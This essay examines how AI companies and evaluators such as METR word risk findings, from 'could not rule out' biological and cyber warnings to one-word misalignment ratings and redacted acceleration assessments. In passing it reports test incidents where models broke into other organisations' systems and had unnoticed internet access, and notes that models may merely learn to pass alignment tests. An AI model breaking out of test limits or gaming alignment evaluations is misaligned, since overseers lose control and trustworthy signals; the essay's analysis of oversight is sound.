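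Two months later, OpenAI made a similar announcement about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had decided to treat the launch as High.

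OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of minor improvements could carry a model across it without any one of them looking decisive. In the new results, the agent did no better than earlier models on a large set of virology questions, but it answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, where OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

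The headlines were worded less carefully than the system card. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) first explained the High rating as meaning the model can help novices, and only later reported that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has "raises" in its headline but "might raise" in its first sentence.

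The companies contributed to the confusion. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a post by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, describing the agent as the first model "we classified as 'High'", although the system card used the more careful word "treat". Anthropic used the label ASL-3 for a set of safeguards, but its system card also refers to "ASL-3 capabilities", so a journalist could easily make the mistake of writing that Opus 4 "is" ASL-3.

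A defender of the first view can reply that even the inaccurate reports told readers that the company had added safeguards, and that these reports erred towards caution. The first point is fair. The second is less reassuring, because if a company later does find that a model has crossed a threshold, readers who believe they heard this a year ago from an exaggerated report have no reason to notice the change.

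Clearer wording can reduce the problem. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says OpenAI classifies the agent as High, then immediately explains that the company believes there is a risk that the agent could help novices and is taking precautions. A reader who has never heard of the framework could understand that explanation without the label.

### How companies word such decisions in 2026

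OpenAI took the same approach to hacking, and this time the public soon learned whether the model had the feared capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI defined this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

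On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of attacks on known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI then built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and took control of a hardened operating system.

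When OpenAI released the model two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) explained the label in plain language: Astra "meets our Critical threshold", which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many protected systems. In November the company rated both versions of GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

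Anthropic has moved further away from describing danger in terms of what it can rule out. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, much like the threshold in the Opus 4 case. CB-2 concerns the rarer expertise needed for new weapons. Anthropic decided to "treat" Claude Fable 5, whose system card dates from June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. It wrote that it judged the later Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them.

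In June, Anthropic judged that its model was below the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". In both cases the company gave its best judgement and acknowledged uncertainty, whereas its 2025 wording mainly reported a decision. The change fits a February 2026 revision of its policy, which put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card.

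Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the uncertain stage its own term by providing for an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The company can then report an early warning without claiming that a model has reached the level itself. This avoids confusing "treated as" with "reached", provided readers know which of the two thresholds a model has crossed.

### A phrase that fits almost any danger

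A second objection is that "could not rule out" is true of so many dangers that readers learn almost nothing from it. A developer can even make the statement true by testing badly.

The phrase is more informative when a company uses it selectively. Suppose a model has a 20% prior probability of being dangerous, and the company would use the phrase for 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. Hearing it should raise a reader's estimate only to 22%. If the company would use it for only 20% of harmless models, the estimate should rise to 53%.

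By this standard the Opus 4 statement was informative, because on the same day Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for the ordinary safeguards and ruled out ASL-4 for both models. The Astra statement was also informative, since OpenAI had rated its previous models below Critical. The biological warning has become more routine. OpenAI repeated its sentence about ChatGPT agent almost word for word in the GPT-5 system card. The repetition may simply be consistent, since a company that takes a precaution with one model has good reason to take it with a successor of similar ability, but it gives readers little information about the new model.

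Outsiders also have trouble checking such statements. Ali (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private*, noted that key results were unavailable when OpenAI made its August announcement. The safeguards can be just as hard to verify. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critique of the 2025 system card, calls any claim of meeting OpenAI's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". This is a serious problem for the first view, which asks the public to focus on what the company has done. If readers can't tell whether the protections are strong, they learn less from the decision than it seems.

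The best reply is that using the phrase still puts the company under pressure to follow through, which saying nothing would not have done. Once OpenAI had said publicly that Astra might be Critical, it would have been awkward to release the model with ordinary safeguards or never mention the question again.

### Warnings as advertising

When a company warns that its product may be dangerously capable, it also tells customers that the product is very capable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her remarks appear in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also argues that the company has focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from today's systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.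 She is criticizing Anthropic's safety policy in general, not the Opus 4 announcement in particular, but the public learns about the policy through announcements like that one.

There is some evidence for the suspicion. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 appeared in TIME as an exclusive, and OpenAI gave its statement about Astra to Axios first (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026). When OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few partners, it was also seeking customers for defensive cybersecurity, which it saw as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Some coverage of Opus 4 read almost like advertising, such as Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

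However, companies lose money and goodwill when they take precautions. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal, sometimes blocked harmless requests and would frustrate some users. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Epoch AI notes in its review that companies also have an incentive to test less thoroughly for biological dangers, or to report less of what they find, because they can then avoid adding safeguards.

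A costly precaution doesn't prove that a company is sincere, because restricting access can make a product more desirable. But a warning can be true even when the company has a commercial motive for giving it. OpenAI stood to gain from Astra's reputation, and the evidence it published in September still supported its August warning, although that evidence came from the company itself.

It is more useful to check whether the company published results that make the model look less impressive. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 includes two such results that an advertisement would probably have left out: every participant in the uplift trial made critical mistakes, and the score on the knowledge questions was slightly lower.

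### What readers need alongside the phrase

"Could not rule out" becomes informative when the developer also says which danger remains possible, how close the results came to showing it, and what evidence would settle the matter.

The description of the danger should include who could do what with the model's help. "Biological risk" is too vague because it could mean either helping a student find published facts or guiding a novice to a working weapon. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions do this well by specifying the kind of person who would get help or, in Astra's case, what the model could do alone.

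To judge how close a model came to the dividing line, readers need the result, the line the developer chose beforehand, and some idea of how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Anthropic published such figures in the system card but not in its announcement. Readers also need enough explanation to use the figures. Epoch AI points out that five times the score of the group without Claude would be 125%, and that Anthropic didn't explain in the system card whether a score above 100% was possible. In August 2026, OpenAI reported only that Astra's performance was strong enough to leave the question open.

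Companies are weakest at explaining what evidence would settle whether a precaution is needed. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills, but it did not commit to any result that would end the precaution. OpenAI gave no such criterion for ChatGPT agent. Without one, a temporary measure can continue indefinitely, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company is still waiting for evidence.

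Anthropic could have fitted all three into a short notice. In this version the figures are real, but the final commitment is invented:

> We don't know whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. In a small trial, people who used it to plan one scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it, though all of them made critical mistakes. We had set a limit of 2.8 times, and the trial was too small for us to be sure the true figure is lower. We are therefore using stronger safeguards. We will remove them only if a larger trial shows the figure is clearly below 2.8.

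## The case for a short overall judgement

Most people who hear about an AI safety test will see only a headline, a shared chart, or one sentence in a news story, and will never read even a notice of that length. Supporters of the second view conclude that the people who know the evidence best should write the most accurate short version they can. For Model M, it might be: "We think this model probably couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, but our tests could have missed something."

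A short overall judgement lets readers know how likely the company thinks the danger is. They can't infer this from its safeguards alone, because stronger safeguards can be the right choice whether the danger is 2% or 60% likely.

In an August 2025 note on how it communicates surprising results, METR describes two extremes. A research group can publish only the conclusion it believes, which is easy to absorb but misleads everyone if the group's general view of AI is wrong. Or it can publish exactly what it observed and let readers decide what it means. This avoids imposing a view, but people who are rushed or new to the subject will misunderstand the results in predictable ways. METR tries to balance the two, and finds this hardest in titles and abstracts, which have no room for most caveats. It accepts that every short summary is somewhat inaccurate, but writes them anyway because readers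 find them useful and would otherwise get them from people who know less.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR's main example is its own trial of AI coding tools, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source software projects, where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

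For these developers and tasks, the trial ruled out the expected benefit much more firmly than it established a slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so one end was close to no effect, but the whole interval was far from the 24% saving that the developers had forecast.

METR considered two headlines for its main chart, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers". The first had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. METR also worried that readers would take the second headline to mean that AI tools were useless, although it had recently found in other research that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

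METR chose the second headline anyway. It was confident that it had measured the slowdown correctly, and thought the word "overestimate" understated a real effect. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier findings, which made it more important to report clearly. If a group plays down results that don't fit its view, its readers are less likely to point out when that view is wrong.

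METR expected many people to see only the chart, so it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle. The final title limited the claim to early-2025 AI and experienced open-source developers, and mentioned the mistaken forecasts. METR had considered using the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, but that gives the subject without the result, and viewers would probably have assumed a result themselves.

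The words "early-2025" in the title soon became important. In February 2026, METR reported the first results of a follow-up trial. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result is conclusive. METR thought the figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. It judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. The original title is still accurate about early 2025, but someone who remembers only "AI slows down developers" is probably out of date.

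METR's choice of headline was reasonable, but it shows that knowing the evidence well doesn't settle what the headline should be. METR could truthfully have led with either the finding most likely to last or the one that most challenged its own expectations.

### How people misread the time horizon

METR put so many qualifiers into the chart partly because readers had misunderstood an earlier result. In March 2025 it had introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Many people thought METR was making a claim about tasks in general, but it had tested mainly software tasks that a computer can mark. The paper discussed this limitation at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer about this in places such as the blog post.

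The misunderstandings continued, and in January 2026 one of the measure's main authors published a long clarification for METR. The time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish a task much faster than a person. It also varies with the kind of task. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and the author put one model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

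A time horizon of five hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over any shorter task to the AI. The measure is based on a 50% success rate, and some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't calculate a horizon for 99% reliability from its existing tests. The author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length.

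People also treated the figures as much more precise than they were. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author wrote that the true figure could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

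The author did stand by the rate of growth. In the original paper, the time horizon doubled every six to seven months over several years, and errors in individual figures barely affect a trend that covers such a wide range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports this. It accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas one plausible kind of error could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

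The number of hours was the easiest part to quote but also the least certain, so a better headline would have given the trend. It would still have needed a date, because by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

### Two changes in Anthropic's ratings

Companies sometimes shorten their judgement even further, to one or two words. In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic rates the probability of each kind of catastrophic risk in words such as "low" or "very low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

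Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the recent incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In the reasoning thezvi quotes, however, Anthropic says that its claims taken together pointed to "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

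A company can reasonably raise its risk rating because it has become less confident in its safety argument, even without new signs of danger. Suppose it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if the argument has a serious flaw. If it is 99% sure that the argument is sound, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If it is only 80% sure, the risk is about 1 in 480, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument has a serious flaw.

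But a reader who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the models behaved worse, became more capable or became harder to assess. These can move in different directions. In a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, published between the other two, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. It also wrote that the model was significantly more capable than any before it and that people used it more autonomously. A one-word rating gives only the net effect of better behaviour, which lowers the risk, and greater ability, which raises it.

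The category had changed too. Anthropic called it "Sabotage" in February, so the two ratings may not cover quite the same thing. thezvi also points out that the August report rates one part of the misalignment risk, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so on this reading the overall rating could not have been "very low".

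The other change concerned known, rather than new, chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The company retroactively corrected its rating, which was no higher than "low" after the correction.

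Anthropic raised its rating for known weapons because a gap in a safeguard had made the earlier rating too favourable. Someone who hears only that two ratings went up would naturally assume that the company's models had become more dangerous in both respects. Anthropic couldn't have reported a gap it didn't know about, but if it had written "low, provided our classifiers work as intended", readers would have known what the rating depended on.

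It can be hard even to tell which word applied. ai.rud.is reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, though with noticeably less conviction. But METR's review of the February report says Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low".

### METR's reviews of the ratings

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026. Each time, it agreed with the company's overall judgement but had serious doubts about how the company had reached or presented it.

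The May review covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would automate research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Part of that evidence was a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk, because it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

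METR also found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a negative one in its summary of the survey. An error like this can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace them, 19 say no and one doesn't reply. If the company reports 20 negative answers, the data appear to rule out a true share of yes answers above 14%, by the same method as the rule of three. If the missing answer would have been yes, the limit is about 22%. The company has treated a lack of information as evidence of absence, which is a small version of the mistake people worry about with null results in general.

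METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is also an argument from absence, but a fairly strong one, because customers would probably have noticed. METR repeated its criticism in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make.

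In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

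This last criticism is about whether the rating process can detect high risk. If a company would call the risk "low" whether or not it was, readers learn nothing from the rating. thezvi has a similar worry about Anthropic's claim that it would probably notice serious misbehaviour. By his account, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in the evaluation that led to the break-ins, and the company didn't notice at the time.

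The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), returned to automated research, this time in the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is AI progress at roughly twice its pace before AI began to speed it up.

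These two judgements are compatible. An early warning threshold is supposed to be well below the point of catastrophe, just as a smoke alarm goes off before a house is in serious danger. But a reader who sees only the word "low" would not guess that the threshold might have been crossed.

Anthropic's public wording made it harder to see how close its estimate was to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that wording with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than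 "less than two".

Both phrases are consistent with a figure of 1.97, but most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" will assume that the threshold is still some way off. If they read "roughly two", they will understand that Anthropic may already have reached it. When an estimate is very close to a threshold, an accurate summary has to include that fact, because the evidence is weakest on which side the estimate falls.

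### The same word for strong and weak evidence

The main objection to short judgements is that a word like "low" can rest on a great deal of evidence or on hardly any. In the two invented accounts of Model M's testing, the tester who spent two days with one prompt and the team that spent eight weeks with hundreds could both sincerely call the risk "low". The tester would largely be reporting what they thought beforehand. A reader who sees only the word will give both judgements the same weight.

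According to METR's May review, Anthropic's rating of "very low" came with a weak survey in February, and by May METR could support the same rating with better evidence. Someone who followed only the ratings would not have known that the evidence had improved.

The type of evidence matters as well as the amount, because it affects how long a rating will remain true. A low rating based on a model's inability to do serious harm may not apply to the next model, while one based on strong safeguards could still hold as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's "low" rested mostly on the model's limited capability. A legislator deciding whether a problem can wait two years would need to know that, and could not learn it from the word "low". Readers also attach very different numbers to such words.

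A shared rating can also hide disagreement about the arguments behind it. thezvi found several of Anthropic's arguments weak and rejected some of its claims, yet wrote that the uncertainty would have led him to "low" even if he had accepted them all. A newspaper could correctly report that the company and one of its critics agreed on the rating, but its readers would wrongly conclude that the critic found the company's case convincing.

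### The summary that readers get anyway

Defenders of the second view can reply that readers who aren't given a short judgement can still get one from others. Coverage of the August report shows the problems this can cause. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a two-sentence summary written by an AI system. The summary mentions increased concerns but omits that Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk "low". The title mentions a rise in cybersecurity risk, although cybersecurity was not among the threats Anthropic rated in the report. The summary also gives these concerns as Anthropic's reason for not releasing Model 2, whereas thezvi, who worked through the 186-page report, could only suggest several possible reasons.

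SiliconANGLE correctly reported that the misalignment rating had moved from "very low" to "low". But it described misalignment as a category of less-than-catastrophic hazards, whereas Anthropic treats it as one of the routes to catastrophe.

These examples support the reply, but they also show its limits, because Anthropic had published a short judgement. Each risk had a rating, and the report opened with an executive summary. A good short version gives journalists an accurate summary, but they may not use it.

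METR's own findings lost detail in the same way. Alongside its November review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the description under the headline of *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), ABC News wrote that the company is developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year", leaving out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

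This suggests putting the most important qualification in the same sentence as the judgement, where it is harder to cut. In November, METR stated in one sentence that the risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can do this too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, covers the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". In ten words, the heading gives readers both the conclusion and a reason to treat it with caution, so a lack of space doesn't justify a company publishing only "low".

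The reply therefore supports writing a short version, but gives little reason to reduce it to a single word. It also doesn't settle who should write the short version. The people who know the evidence best usually work for the company that built the model, and they have reasons to prefer a reassuring word. METR has less at stake commercially, and it describes its freedom to publish awkward results as a key benefit of being an independent non-profit. But its independence had limits here. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it didn't use that right or remove anything. For the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take METR's word for much of it.

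## The case for publishing the evidence and letting outsiders judge

Supporters of the third view want evaluators to ask for less of that trust. If evaluators publish the evidence behind a conclusion, outsiders can check the reasoning and may disagree. For Model M, the developer would release the tasks, prompts and records of all 300 attempts, except anything that would help someone make a weapon.

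Cotra's September 2026 essay makes this case for loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the science of this risk is too young to support firm verdicts. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

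Cotra argues that most of the safety claims companies make are too vague to prove or disprove, which is a problem for the outside audits that many people were discussing at the time. An inspector can check a building against a building code, but no such code exists yet for loss-of-control risk. She would rather have outside groups produce evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much as possible of what they learn. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

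*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly argues that companies should publish reports that compile the evidence and discuss the biggest problems with their own processes, rather than safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* adds a practical reason to separate evidence from verdicts. Producing facts and analysing them may take such different skills that it isn't obvious one organisation should do both.

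Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. First, companies could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it and test whether it works for them. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share such details in private, so they mostly learn from one another's publications, which are rarely detailed enough. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Third, readers could judge the evaluators. When a group announces only a verdict, it is very hard to tell whether it investigated thoroughly or went easy on the company.

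Members of the public would not need to read the evidence to get these benefits. They would gain from better standards and from specialists who notice when a conclusion is wrong.

Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have trade secrets. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

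### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR fell much further short of that ideal in its next big investigation, which examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

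METR had unusually deep access, but with limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Publishing evidence can't help readers judge a question that nobody could investigate.

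METR's main conclusion was that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that these are tasks software can grade. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained on this index about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

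That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies across tasks, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore depends partly on evidence other than the index.

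METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If so, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain.

Readers can examine the index, but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

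Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Data on why research is going faster could help a competitor speed up too, and if rapid progress is the danger, publishing them could make it worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

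The redacted evidence may make METR's case stronger than it looks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying this. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Better rules could narrow the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers would have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and evaluators would say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. METR's agreement met the last condition, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. However, a right to remove anything non-public is not narrow. Where secrecy is justified, someone other than the public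 could still see the evidence, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

Even the redacted assessment changed what outsiders could conclude. Before it came out, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The assessment's scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe.

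### What readers can do with the evidence

Specialists quickly used METR's figures. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods start improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments and researchers' labour. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

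Anyone who knows the method can check these steps. For example, a reader who thinks labour matters twice as much as experiments would get about 4 instead of about 6 at the middle of Cotra's range. But outsiders can't fully check the starting point, a doubling caused mostly by AI, because METR's reasons for attributing the doubling to AI are redacted.

Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That week, the company had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Evidence that lets an outsider challenge a company on an important point is valuable even if few people can follow the calculation.

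For non-experts, though, raw results can be worse than a summary. METR's public findings include speed-up figures of 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.9 and 12. The largest comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls measure how productive people feel, not how fast the models improve, but a newcomer could easily take the figure of 12 for the main result. Evaluators therefore have to give readers the data along with a judgement of how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

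### Two accounts of a 186-page report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how published evidence reaches the public. It is 186 pages long, so mainly specialists will read it, and even they may struggle. thezvi, who has followed such documents for years, found it rough to get through and apologised in advance for any misinterpretations. Some of its claims were hard for an outsider to evaluate. Most people who heard about the report relied on someone else's account.

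Benzinga (2026), a financial news outlet, opened with automated research. It reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems, and that AI has made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It added that Anthropic has become less confident about this because its most concrete tests are saturated. In a few sentences, readers get a finding, the company's doubt about it and the reason for the doubt, but not the risk ratings or any explanation of how Anthropic compared its current speed with its speed without AI.

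thezvi's account is far longer and begins with misalignment. It goes through Anthropic's numbered claims and gives an opinion on each. thezvi accepts that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but finds the arguments about misalignment that appears only in certain situations "pretty weak". He also rejects the claim that Anthropic had considered enough possible routes to catastrophe. A reader learns which parts of the argument are in dispute, which the news story's opening doesn't convey.

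The longer account also brings together results that differ on how far Model 2 is ahead of the released model, Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher on CoBench, Anthropic's test of research ability, but only 1.5 points higher on the index METR later used, a lead of about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2's ability.

thezvi's account is harder to use because he switches quickly between paraphrasing Anthropic and disagreeing with it, and often assumes that readers know the field. A newcomer would have trouble separating the company's case from the criticism. Readers would think the report was mainly about faster research if they read only Benzinga's opening, or mainly about misalignment if they read only the first half of thezvi's post.

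Benzinga accurately repeated the original's wording, "not yet twice as fast", but its readers could not tell from that phrase how close Anthropic's private estimate was to 2.

A short account can still convey uncertainty. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) summarizes METR's assessment in two minutes and still gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, gives the lower estimate of 1.4 and mentions the redactions.

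### The same finding at three lengths

Layered reporting tries to serve all these readers by stating one finding at several lengths. METR's November review of the August report comes close, since its executive summary opens with a one-sentence verdict and the full review follows. METR's assessment of Anthropic could be layered like this:

| Length | Contents |
|---|---|
| One sentence | "Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3, and most of the key evidence is secret." |
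| One page | How METR measured the change, why including other developers gives a lower figure, how much of the change it attributes to AI, and what Anthropic removed |
| Full report | The public data, every alternative analysis, the interview methods, the list of redactions and any conflicts of interest |

An evaluator's conflicts of interest can matter a good deal. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few readers need this detail in a one-sentence summary, but anyone judging the evaluator should be able to find it.

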